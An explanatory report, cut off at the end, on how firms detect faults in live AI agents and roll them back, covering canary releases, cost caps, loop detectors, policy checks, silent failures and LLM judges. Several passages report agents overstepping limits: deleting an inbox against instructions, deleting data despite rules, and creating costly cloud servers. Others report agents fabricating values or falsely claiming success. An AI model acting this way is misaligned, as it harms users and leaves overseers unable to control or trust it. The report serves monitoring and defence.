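# Automatic and human-judged rollback triggers for AI agents in live business use

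## What counts as a rollback and what sets one off

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools, for example to issue a refund or change an account. An agent can misinform a customer, as a chatbot can, but it can also send that customer the wrong amount of money. Firms that use agents for live work therefore need a way to stop or reverse a change to the agent that goes badly. They usually use a rollback, a common software practice in which the firm returns traffic from the current version of the agent to an earlier one.

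*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five customer support agents at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. The agents handle card delivery, debt, credit limits, card management and product questions. The card-delivery agent has three tools, which fetch the customer's profile, check where the card is, and order a replacement. It follows a routine adapted from the procedures of human staff, and it hands the conversation to a person when a case falls outside the routine, when it cannot get the data it needs, or when it has low confidence in its answer.

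### Agent versions and canary releases

An agent version is the set of parts that determines the agent's behaviour: model, prompt (the written instructions the model receives), tools, retrieved documents and settings. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) adds the agent's stored memory and the logic that orders its steps. Changing any of these makes a new version, because the parts depend on each other. Nubank's engineers saw this when they moved their card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. GPT-4.1 had looked up the customer's data before replying without being told to. GPT-5 followed instructions more literally and skipped the lookup until the engineers added a line requiring it. A firm that restores an old prompt but keeps the new model may end up with a combination that nobody has run before.

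Cloud platforms store versions of an agent for their customers, but a stored version may not include every setting. Google Cloud's *Manage revisions and traffic* defines a "revision" as a fixed snapshot of an agent, and the firm sets the percentage of traffic each revision receives. A change to a setting outside the snapshot takes effect in every revision at once, so moving traffic back to an older revision does not undo it. By default, the platform sends all traffic to the newest revision.

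Teams also have to choose which earlier version to restore. *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, warns against defaulting to the previous version, which may have gone out an hour ago and never proved stable. It recommends that teams mark one version as known to be good, aim to restore it in under five minutes, and rehearse the procedure every quarter.

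A canary release limits the damage a faulty version can do before it is rolled back. The firm gives the new version a small share of traffic and compares it with the old version before going further. Nubank starts new versions at between 1% and 5% of traffic, while AWS suggests 5% to 10%. Nubank watches customer satisfaction, error rate, the share of customers helped without a person, and the escalation rate (the share of conversations passed to a human). Lonkar notes that a firm can also limit the customers exposed, the tools enabled, the number of tool calls and the budget, and suggests that an agent able to alter records may need human approval for its actions in place of a live trial.

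In an invented example, a billing-support agent handles 20,000 conversations a day, and 2% of them, or 400, contain a serious error. The firm gives a new version 5% of the traffic, or 1,000 conversations a day. The new version has a fault that doubles its error rate to 4%, so it makes 40 serious errors a day instead of the 20 the old version would have made. Across the whole service, the daily total rises from 400 to 420 and the error rate from 2% to 2.1%. Hardly anyone would notice that rise on a chart of the whole service, but a chart of the new version alone would show the doubled rate, so the firm has to record its measurements separately for each version. If the firm had released the new version to everyone, the fault would have added 400 serious errors a day instead of 20.

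### Four ways to respond

People in the industry often use "rollback" loosely for any retreat. Four different responses hide under the word, and they suit different faults.

- A rollback in the strict sense works when the earlier version lacks the fault. If the billing database has started to return wrong balances, both versions will quote wrong balances and a rollback achieves nothing.
- A pause stops the agent and passes its work to people or to a simpler system. It ends the agent's errors whatever their cause, but in the example it leaves up to 20,000 conversations a day for somebody else to handle.
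- Removing one permission is a narrower pause. The billing agent loses its refund tool, say, and goes on answering questions while staff issue the refunds.
- A lower traffic share keeps the new version running on fewer customers. Cutting it from 5% to 1% brings its serious errors down from 40 a day to 8. It also means that the team waits five times as long to see the same number of conversations, so this is a poor choice when the team needs evidence quickly.

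### From signal to action

Each of these responses is the last link in a chain of signal, detector, decision and action. A signal is something measurable that changes when the agent gets worse, such as the share of its refunds that the finance department later reverses. A detector is the rule or person that reads the signal. The trigger is the condition or judgment that sets off the pause or rollback.

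The process can fail at any step. The fault may not affect the signal, or the detector may not be sensitive enough to pick it up. The person who sees the alert may lack the authority to act on it, which is why Lonkar wants every canary release to have an explicit stop condition and an explicit authority to stop. The rollback itself can also fail. AWS points out that a rollback procedure written six months ago and never run may not work.

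Firms decide whether to roll back in three main ways. In the first, the system automatically rolls back or pauses when a measurement crosses a preset limit, called a hard threshold. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a 2026 survey of the field, gives data-leak alerts and abnormal patterns of tool calls as examples of such triggers. In the second, the system alerts the on-call engineer, who decides what to do. In the third, the system acts at once, and a person later confirms the rollback or restores the new version. AWS's guidance allows a rollback to start from an automatic alarm or to wait for manual approval.

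The value of a fast response depends on how many customers the version reaches. In the billing example, the fault adds about 17 serious errors an hour at full traffic, so an engineer who takes 45 minutes to respond allows about 13 more. In the canary release, it adds fewer than one an hour, so the same delay does very little harm. This calculation treats all serious errors as equal, so a low error rate would not reassure a firm whose agent had begun to show customers each other's bank details.

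### False alarms and missed regressions

A regression is a change that makes the agent worse. A false alarm occurs when a detector flags a version that is not at fault, and a missed regression occurs when it fails to flag one that is. If the firm acts on a false alarm and withdraws a sound version, that is a false rollback.

Suppose a team releases 100 versions over some period and 20 of them are regressions.

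| | Trigger fires | Trigger stays quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound version | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running reliable services, defines precision as the proportion of detected events that were significant, and recall as the proportion of significant events that were detected. The detector's precision is 16 out of 24, or 67%, and its recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Google also uses detection time, the delay before the alert goes out. Even with perfect recall, a detector that took a week to fire would let the billing fault cause 140 more serious errors in the canary release, or 2,800 at full traffic.

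Precision also depends on the share of releases that are regressions. If better testing reduces that share to 5 of the next 100 versions, the same detector catches 4 of them and raises 9 or 10 false alarms among the 95 sound versions. Precision drops below a third, and an on-call engineer who sees only the alerts could reasonably conclude that the detector had broken.

### Why agents are harder to judge than ordinary software

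The table rests on the assumption that someone can eventually tell which versions were regressions. This is often simple with conventional software, because a tester can compare the output with a known correct one. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) explain in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* why this method fails for agents. The same request can produce several different but equally acceptable replies, so a test has to allow for legitimate variation and still catch real failures. The same test can also pass on one run and fail on the next when nothing has changed. An engineer who replays a failed conversation may therefore see it succeed and not know whether the failure came from a defect or from chance.

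Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this variation in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the model allowed it. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while four successes out of five give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Consistency was low for all 15 models, including the newest. A firm watching a canary release therefore learns little about a version from a single bad conversation and has to compare rates over many conversations.

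Conventional programs often stop with an error message when they fail, but Huo and colleagues note that an agent can misread a request early on, continue, and give a confident but wrong answer. If the automated indicators stay normal throughout, the result is a silent failure. The risk is especially high in billing work. Rabanser and colleagues also ran the models through 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks, and for every model the most common rule violation was an incorrect charge or refund. A language model identified the violations, so the counts include any mistakes it made. The most capable recent models broke the rules least often overall.

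Lonkar stresses that a rollback restores the agent's configuration but does not undo actions the agent has already completed, such as paying a refund to the wrong person.

### How many firms have done it

The most widely quoted figure comes from a survey by Sinch, a company that sells communications infrastructure to businesses. In Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), 74% of respondents whose organisations had a live customer-communications agent said they had rolled one back or shut one down. The figure was 81% among those who described their guardrails as fully mature. Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) describes the sample as 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries and six industries, surveyed in January 2026, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Sinch commissioned the survey, and an outside panel company recruited the respondents.

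The 74% rollback figure is a share of enterprises with an agent already live, though news coverage often gave it as a share of all enterprises. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) puts those with a live agent at 62% of the sample, or roughly 1,570 respondents. In the same release, 31% cited exposure of personal data as the cause, 22% an invented answer or a risk to the brand, 16% a lack of auditability (they could not establish what had gone wrong), and 4% something else. A further 24% reported no rollback and 2% did not know. These are shares of everyone who answered. Among only those who reported a rollback, about 42% cited exposure of personal data.

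The 81% may reflect mature firms detecting more failures. Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, told Customer Experience Dive that the most advanced organisations "aren't failing less; they're seeing failures sooner", and Greg Carlucci, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the high rate almost a positive because it showed firms trying to get their agents right. The figure may also show that governance (a firm's policies, guardrails and monitoring) does not prevent failures. In Sinch's own release, Morris says that mature teams would roll back less if governance were the fix, and he blames data, workflows, integrations and unusual cases.

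The survey data cannot show which of these explanations is right, because they count withdrawals and include no independent count of faults. Rollbacks were reported by 77% of technical leaders and 69% of business leaders, which suggests that people closer to the system know of more of them and gives some support to better detection. But respondents were asked whether an agent had *ever* been withdrawn, so some firms may have built their mature guardrails because of an earlier rollback. Respondents also rated their own maturity.

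Sinch has a commercial interest in the second reading. In its release, it argues that the real weakness is communications infrastructure, which it sells. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with that infrastructure and confidence in deploying AI. But Sinch also reports that confident firms roll back about as often as everyone else, so the correlation does little to explain rollbacks.

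The question's wording also limits the figure. The question covered agents "rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure", so the figure counts both a five-minute return to last week's version and the permanent closure of a service. It leaves out firms that withdrew a version only because it was slow, expensive or slightly worse than the previous one. Such rollbacks may be the most common kind for teams that use canary releases.

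## Error, cost and policy-violation signals

Agent versions that are slow, expensive or have repeated tool-call failures are among the easiest to catch, because the evidence reaches the firm's logs within seconds or minutes. The logs record the result, duration and cost of each step, such as a call to the model or to a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives these records common names, so that different monitoring products can read them. The logs usually give cost in tokens, the word fragments by which suppliers price a model's input and output.

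A firm can calculate six signals from such logs. The examples come from the billing agent.

| Signal | Calculation | A fault that raises it | A harmless event that raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tool calls | Calls that return an error ÷ all tool calls | A new prompt leads the agent to send account numbers in the wrong format | Customers mistype their account numbers |
| Timeouts | Calls with no reply within the time limit ÷ all calls | The agent requests ten years of invoices when it needs one | The billing database slows down at month end |
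| Unfinished tasks | Tasks with no recorded outcome ÷ tasks started | The agent runs out of permitted steps | Customers close the chat once they have their answer |
| Loops | Runs with at least one repeated step ÷ all runs | The agent ignores the result of a lookup and repeats it | A customer asks the agent to check the balance again |
| Cost per task | Tokens or money spent ÷ tasks started | The agent loops, or retrieves needlessly long documents | More customers bring complicated disputes |
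| Blocked actions | Actions that a policy check refuses ÷ actions attempted | The new version requests refunds without looking up the limit | A billing mistake leads many customers to ask for large refunds |

Most of the harmless events affect the old and new versions alike, so a firm running a canary release can rule out many of them by comparing the two versions over the same hours.

The error rate per tool call can fall even when an agent gets worse. Suppose one of the four tool calls in a conversation fails, a rate of 25%. If a new version also repeats a successful lookup 16 more times, the conversation has one failure in 20 calls, and the rate drops to 5%. Measuring the share of conversations with at least one failed call avoids this problem. Cost per task can be similarly misleading if a team leaves out unfinished tasks, because this excludes runs that looped until something stopped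 them.

### Detecting a loop

*DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeat of any earlier tool call in the run, with the same arguments and the same result. Differences in how the call is formatted don't count. The loop rate is the percentage of runs with at least one repeat. In one run, an agent was counting clusters of servers on a grid, with one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark it as visited. It searched three times without marking anything and got the same coordinates each time.

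Other detectors look for repeated calls and ignore their results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) flags any call that appears twice within a set number of steps. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a fingerprint of each of its last 20 calls and catches a loop within three repetitions. Its developers added this check because their existing step limits reacted much later.

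A loop detector that ignores the results of repeated calls is simple, but it will flag an agent that checks a pending payment until it clears. *DeLoop*'s definition treats "cleared" as new information, though it would still count a second "pending" as a repeat. A detector that requires identical results will miss a loop if the billing tool timestamps every reply, because no two replies match unless the team strips the timestamps out. Both rules also miss an agent that alters its arguments slightly on each attempt. For such cases, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests a check that fires when the task's state has not changed for several steps, and a hard limit on steps, for example 50.

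### A cap per task and a daily budget

Suppose a billing conversation normally takes five steps and costs 10 cents, and the whole service costs $2,000 a day. A faulty new version makes one in ten conversations loop for 25 steps.

The agent sends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so each step costs more than the one before. If every step adds the same amount of text, the cost of n steps is proportional to 1 + 2 + … + n, or n(n + 1)/2. Five steps therefore cost 15 units and 25 steps cost 325. If a normal five-step conversation costs $0.10, one that loops for 25 steps costs about $2.17. If one conversation in ten loops, the average cost is about $0.31, three times the normal figure. Suppliers' discounts for repeated text would reduce the increase, but Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that input accounted for most of the cost of coding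 agents even with such discounts.

Suppose the firm caps each conversation at 50 cents and checks the cap before every call to the model. Eleven steps cost 44 cents and a twelfth would bring the total to 52, so the check blocks the twelfth. A conversation starts to loop about every 14 minutes in the canary release and about every 43 seconds at full traffic, so the cap starts blocking calls within minutes of the release.

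An alert set at a daily budget of $3,000 fires far later, if at all. In the canary release, the fault raises total spending only from $2,000 to about $2,200, which is still under the limit. At full traffic, the agent spends about $6,100 a day and passes $3,000 shortly before noon. The alert may come even later if the firm relies on its cloud bill. AWS updates its budget data up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, so the firm might not learn of the problem until near midnight.

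The cap would miss a fault that raised every conversation evenly to 30 cents. The firm could catch that fault by comparing average cost per conversation between versions. Lowering the cap to 25 cents would also catch it, but would cut off legitimate work, because costs vary a lot even without a fault. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 coding problems. The most expensive run of a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. In the expensive runs, the models repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Accuracy stopped improving at intermediate cost, so a generous cap would probably cut off few runs that would have succeeded, at least in coding.

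A cap also stops only the conversation that hits it and leaves the faulty version in service. The rollback signal is the share of conversations that hit the cap, which in this example rises from almost zero to 10%.

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends limits for each pass through the agent's reasoning loop, each task, and each day. It also recommends slowing the agent down as the daily budget runs low, so that a busy day does not shut down the service. If the agent delegates work to other agents, they must inherit its limit, which AWS points out would otherwise be meaningless.

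A team can search an agent's code for loops with no effective limit before release. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) tests a program that does this. Six of the program's warnings on real projects were false because the loops were limited indirectly, for example by a framework's default of three iterations. A comparison with other tools found seven loops that the program had missed.

*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a case from the security firm Mandiant, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives a second-hand account of it. When an accounting agent at a financial company encountered a corrupted record, its formatting tool failed and the agent retried more than 15,000 times in under an hour. It made over four calls a second at roughly $3.30 each, so a $100 cap on the task would have stopped it at about the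 thirtieth call.

A cap on tokens does not limit what an agent spends through its tools. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes an agent with full access to an AWS account, whose operator had asked it to scan a hobbyist network. The agent set up five large servers, then duplicated them by repeating the setup. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. The new servers appeared in AWS's logs within minutes, but their cost took up to a day to appear in its billing data. An alert on the creation of large servers would have fired when the agent created the first one.

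### Rates and single events

A failed-call rate of 3% may be alarming or ordinary, depending on the old version's rate, so every rate needs a baseline. It also needs enough traffic. If the billing agent makes three tool calls per conversation, the canary release makes about ten calls in five minutes. When 1% of calls normally fail, a single chance failure among those ten produces a 10% failure rate, ten times the baseline.

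Some events justify stopping the agent the first time they happen, such as when it shows one customer another customer's bank details or pays a refund above its limit. These events are normally very rare, so even one is strong evidence of a fault, and the harm may be impossible to reverse.

If a check blocks a prohibited $5,000 refund, no money leaves the firm, and the attempt counts toward the blocked-action rate. If the refund goes through, both the agent and the check have failed. The firm should then remove the refund tool from every version of the agent, because the old version may have the same gap.

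ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, has collected cases of agents breaking written rules. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. She had to switch off her computer to stop it. Yue later explained that the agent had lost the instruction because the inbox was so large. Another agent, Cursor, deleted a user's data even though its rules prohibited destructive commands the user had not requested. An instruction in a prompt influences the model but does not prevent the action, so a firm needs a separate check to enforce a limit.

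### How a policy check decides

The simplest checks examine the agent's request to a tool before the tool runs. For a refund, a program outside the agent checks that the amount is within the limit and that the account belongs to the logged-in customer, then allows or blocks the request. AWS sells a version that applies the rules at the gateway between the agent and its tools, where a manipulated prompt cannot change them.

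When a policy-violation rule makes a mistake, the cause is usually a mismatch between the rule and the policy it is meant to enforce, not a misread number. With a $200 refund limit, two refunds of $150 both pass unless the rule adds up the day's payments. The same rule blocks a $250 refund that a supervisor has approved by telephone. An account check may treat a parent who manages a child's phone contract as a stranger.

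The agent's written replies are harder to check. To find exposed data, a filter can search each reply for account numbers and email addresses and compare them with the customer's own record. It will raise a false alarm if an order number has the same format as an account number, and it will miss a reply that describes another customer's debts without quoting a number. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) warns that filters based on wording alone are fragile, because attackers can change characters, formatting or language and keep the meaning. An LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output) can take meaning into account, but it adds delay and also makes mistakes.

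A check needs to be most accurate when a single flag can stop the agent. If a billing agent handles 20,000 conversations a day, a check that wrongly flags one acceptable conversation in 10,000 would stop it about twice a day. A firm might let such a check block the reply automatically, but stop the agent only after a second check confirms the problem.

### Platform guidance and automatic switching

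AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* makes automatic rollback the default when quality measurements breach a limit after release, and keeps manual rollback for unusual cases. When a tool is failing, AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends that the agent stop calling it, use an alternative or pass the work to a person, and try the tool again later. This suits problems such as a broken billing database, which rolling back the agent would not fix. On cost, AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* calls for detecting loops and bursts of tool calls within minutes.

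Microsoft's training module *Automate rollback procedures* describes how to connect monitoring alerts to a script that restores an earlier version without approval and then notifies the on-call team. LaunchDarkly, which sells software for switching product features on and off, offers a similar service called adaptive triggers. *Adaptive Triggers* (Yap, 2026) announced it as a limited trial in May 2026.

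| Source | Signal | Published threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Error rate | More than twice the baseline | Rollback, within 5 minutes |
| Microsoft | Response time of the slowest 5% | More than 150% of the target | Rollback, within 10 minutes |
| Microsoft | Replies in the wrong data format | More than 1% | Rollback, within 15 minutes |
| AWS | Failing tool | 50% errors in 60 seconds, or 5 timeouts in a row | Cutoff, with a retry every 30 seconds |
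| AWS | Unusual cost | 2 or 3 standard deviations from normal | Alert and investigation |
| Yap | Errors from the model's host | More than 10 in five minutes | Switch to another host |

These numbers are illustrations. Microsoft calls its thresholds typical and AWS offers its tool cutoffs as examples, but none of the three companies gives data on how often the thresholds trigger false alarms or which failures they miss. Microsoft's error rate counts tool failures, model timeouts and invalid output, so a wrong refund that the payment tool accepts counts as a success. The billing fault could double the number of serious errors without changing the error rate.

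A firm would also need to change Microsoft's sample script before using it in a canary release. The script searches the inactive versions for one to restore, but in a canary release the stable version is still active and handles 95% of the traffic, so the script would miss it. According to the module, a team that rolls back one agent should also roll back any agents that depend on it and went out in the same release.

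LaunchDarkly's service switches between configurations the team has prepared in advance. According to Yap, the switch takes under 200 milliseconds, because the application already holds the alternative. In the announcement's example, the service moves the same model from one cloud host to another, which helps in an outage but would not fix a bad prompt. By August, customers could also attach the triggers to ordinary software features, as Groberman (2026) announced in *Safeguard your code and agents with adaptive triggers*.

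The product's documentation, LaunchDarkly's *Adaptive triggers*, lets a team choose a fixed threshold or one based on deviation from normal, and a time window. A trigger can also fire on a single matching session, which suits events such as a data leak. Several settings could surprise a team:

- A trigger counts matching events across the whole environment, including those from other software. Errors elsewhere could therefore switch a sound agent version.
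- A threshold set as a count, such as ten failures in five minutes, becomes easier to reach as traffic grows, even if the failure rate stays the same.
- Triggers bypass the approval that a firm may require for other changes, both when a member of staff creates one and when it fires.
- Triggers do not work while an experiment is running on the same configuration. A firm that ran its canary comparison as a LaunchDarkly experiment would have no automatic switch during the trial.

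## Wrong answers that raise no alert

An error-rate trigger can fire only if some part of the system reports an error. Suppose a customer who paid an $80 bill this morning asks the billing agent what they owe while the billing database is overloaded.

1. The lookup tool gets no answer from the database in time, so it returns yesterday's balance of $80 from its cache, a store of recent results.
2. The result arrives quickly and in the right format, with the status code that web services use for success (200).
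3. Nothing in the result marks the figure as old, so the model writes a polite reply telling the customer that they owe $80.
4. The customer pays again. The log records a successful tool call, a normal response time and a finished task.

The error rate does not change, and response times may even improve, because a cache is faster than a busy database. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a similar fault in a live system. A user profile service began to time out, and the system filled the gaps with cached or default values. The eligibility rules treated these profiles as complete and wrongly approved some requests. The logs showed no failures, and someone found the problem only by comparing the timing of the slowdowns with the shift in approvals.

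A stale database affects both versions of the agent, so a canary comparison will not reveal it. But a new version can cause a silent failure by sending a tool a badly worded request. *SilentProbe* (2026) gives an example from a commercial search service. A search for vice-presidents at firms with 51 to 200 employees returned 28,417 results with the range written as "51,200". With "51-200", the service ignored the range and returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no range. With "vice_president" in place of the service's own term, "vp", it returned nothing. All of these requests returned status 200.

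Many services return wrong answers without raising an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases, and 11 of them answered at least one with a normal-looking wrong result. One count was 691 times too large. The researchers then gave agents a simulated catalogue that returned wrong counts without an error. Agents built on seven open models reported a wrong count in 74% of these runs, and three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models did so in 59% to 89%.

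Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, had ten recent models take over half-finished e-commerce tasks in which one earlier tool result was correct, plausible but wrong, or visibly missing. With the wrong value, the models completed about half as many tasks as with the correct one, and fewer than with the missing one. They often did not notice the error. When they did, they sometimes did not look the value up again, or looked it up but did not carry the correction through to the answer.

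Firms can prevent some of these errors by making their tools report failures. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents made up the missing value, or invented a reason for withholding it, after 10% to 25% of tool failures. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response flagged the failure, and adding one sentence to the prompt cut it about tenfold. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), fabrication was most common, at up to 38% of runs, when the tool returned partial data. If the billing tool had returned "balance unavailable" instead of the cached $80, it would probably have prevented the second payment.

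### How long silent failures last

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner by chat. In one case, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and a logging function wrote the error message where the next step expected notes. A model asked to find themes in those notes wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models), and the system sent it to the owner as a routine digest.

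The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks showed no problem during most of the incidents. A person reading the output found about 70% of the failures. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing checks would not have fully prevented any of them, but that checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from recurring.

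In the 60-day failure, the operating system was blocking a backup. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. A firm's detectors can fail in the same way unless they distinguish a check that found nothing from one that was blocked.

Wu studied one system, whose owner may have been unusually attentive. The sample includes only failures that the automated indicators had missed for a time, so the tests were bound to do badly. It also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet, so the true durations may be longer. Only four of the 22 failures were cases where bad input became a false statement. The largest class, with eight, covered skipped operational steps and faulty diagnostic tools. The 70% figure may not carry over to a billing service, because the owner in Wu's study knew what the daily digests should look like,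 whereas a billing customer sees one conversation and may have no reason to doubt it.

Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, collected 36 public incidents from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press. Nineteen of them (53%) were silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent. Five incidents were failures of the evaluation itself, which are silent by Bajaj's definition. Excluding those five, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) were silent.

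Many of Bajaj's incidents did not involve agents. The sources include a case in which a lawyer filed citations that ChatGPT had invented, and the inquiry into the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999. Public records are also more likely to include severe failures. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. A second annotator agreed with Bajaj on the type of failure in all 20 incidents checked, but that annotator was Pandey, whose work Bajaj cites.

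Pandey's study lists seven failure modes in live agents. One is the stale fallback described above. The others are:

- an early mistake that later steps build on
- a narrowing range of outputs
- different decisions on the same request when it arrives through different channels
- a correct decision with a wrong explanation
- shortcuts that the system takes under heavy load
- the pursuit of a substitute goal, such as clicks, at the expense of what users want

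Pandey reports that no standard metric detects more than two of the seven. But the comparison covers only text-similarity scores, accuracy and public benchmarks, and omits much of what a firm would monitor in live use. As evidence, Bajaj cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while the variety of outputs collapsed. Pandey simulated this case and held accuracy at that level by design, so it illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is.

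Pandey also proposes counting partial responses, which are correctly formatted tool results with missing or default values. If the billing tool labelled every balance that came from the cache, the firm could set an alert on the share of lookups that returned a cached balance.

### People and LLM judges

To find the remaining silent failures, a firm has to check what the agent told its customers. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of teams used human checks, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rules.

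A reviewer who read only the transcript would probably approve the $80 reply, because it is fluent and matches the tool result. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would also need the payment record, which slows each review. Small samples also make it hard to tell a faulty version from a sound one. Someone who reads 50 conversations a day from the canary release will find two serious errors on average if the version is faulty and one if it is sound. On about one day in eight, they will find none in the faulty version. Human review is more useful for discovering new kinds of faults, which the firm can then write automatic checks to detect.

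Some teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* use a judge to decide which responses people review. The judge scores its confidence in each response, experts review the low-confidence ones, and the team also reads a random sample of the rest. Without that sample, nobody would see the mistakes the judge confidently approved.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 161 labelled prompts. The model caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which the agent had received corrupted content, the kind of failure closest to the $80 balance case.

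Better instructions may not help judge models much. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models on agents that claimed a success they had not achieved. It measured how often a judge rated a false success as more suspect than a real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. No combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.65 on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, even when the judge had the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a long, complicated series of tool calls as evidence that the agent had done the job.

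False-alarm rates vary even more. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that assessed only the outcome flagged 33% of clean runs. A judge that assessed each step flagged none of them with one model and all of them with a smaller one.

A firm can also fail to use what its judge finds. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's ordering agent for food and drink brands. In one batch, the automatic checks caught two of nine recurring problems. In a batch of 100 generated conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic gate flagged nothing.

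The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the order confirmation or the cart. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use the scores. Connecting the notes directly to the gate would have created a different problem, because the gate would then have failed 57% of conversations.

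### Anomaly monitors and deterministic checks

An anomaly monitor flags runs that differ from normal ones. Dubey's monitor converts each step into numbers that describe the wording, the model's uncertainty, the tool call and its timing. It learns from healthy runs to predict the next step, adds up its prediction errors as a run proceeds, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. This takes less than a millisecond per step, far less than a call to a judge. In Dubey's main comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failures but also flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%).

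A deterministic check applies a fixed rule and always gives the same result for the same run. Dubey's main check recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results. On the same runs, it caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs. Adding a second rule, which confirms that the agent made every call the task required, raised the share caught to 96%. Dubey had written the rules after inspecting failures in these runs, so tested them unchanged on 120 new runs. There, the recomputation caught 54% of failures, the two rules together caught 93%, and neither flagged any of the 64 healthy runs.

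Most of the agents in Dubey's study used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, that run on a local computer. Arithmetic mistakes were their most common failure. Current commercial models make fewer such mistakes, so recomputing totals would probably catch a smaller share of their failures.

Even so, Dubey's rates show how much false alarms matter. The table applies them to 1,000 conversations with a sound version of the billing agent, containing 20 serious errors, and 1,000 with the faulty version, containing 40.

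| Detector | Flags, sound version | Flags, faulty version | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 62 | 72 | 16% |
| Anomaly monitor | 182 | 189 | 4% |
| Recomputed totals | 12 | 24 | 100% |

The number of serious errors doubles, but the judge's flags increase by only about a sixth, because about 50 false alarms hide the change. The last row assumes that recomputation never raises a false alarm. It raised none in 63 healthy runs, but the true rate could still be nearly 5%, which would make the check little better than the judge. A firm can measure the rate by running the check on thousands of old conversations before letting it trigger rollbacks. If the check is wrong about a discount, for example, it will make the same mistake every time, and an engineer can correct it.

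### When the tool is wrong

Recomputing totals would not catch the $80 error, because the agent repeated the tool's figure correctly. Dubey concludes that a wrong but well-formed number is undetectable without an outside reference. *RITE* similarly excludes stale values from its tests because an agent cannot recognise one without evidence of when it was true. The billing firm could supply that evidence by attaching a time to every balance, and could then reject any balance more than a few minutes old.

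Another option is to ask the tool further questions whose answers must agree. Dip and colleagues do this for counts. The number of records that meet a condition, plus the number that do not, must equal the total without the condition. If the numbers don't add up, the tool has answered incorrectly. Their program makes the extra queries outside the model.

When the program only warned the agent about a failed check, the agent still gave a wrong count in 70% of runs. When the program withheld the number, the rate fell to 1.7%. In nearly all the other runs, the agent said it could not determine the count, so a billing service would have to pass many of these conversations to staff. The method also misses errors that are consistent with each other. On six new types of fault, it reduced wrong answers only from 61% to 25%. In the billing example, a cached balance and a cached list of payments could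 agree even though both were a day old.

### Recalibrating after a model change

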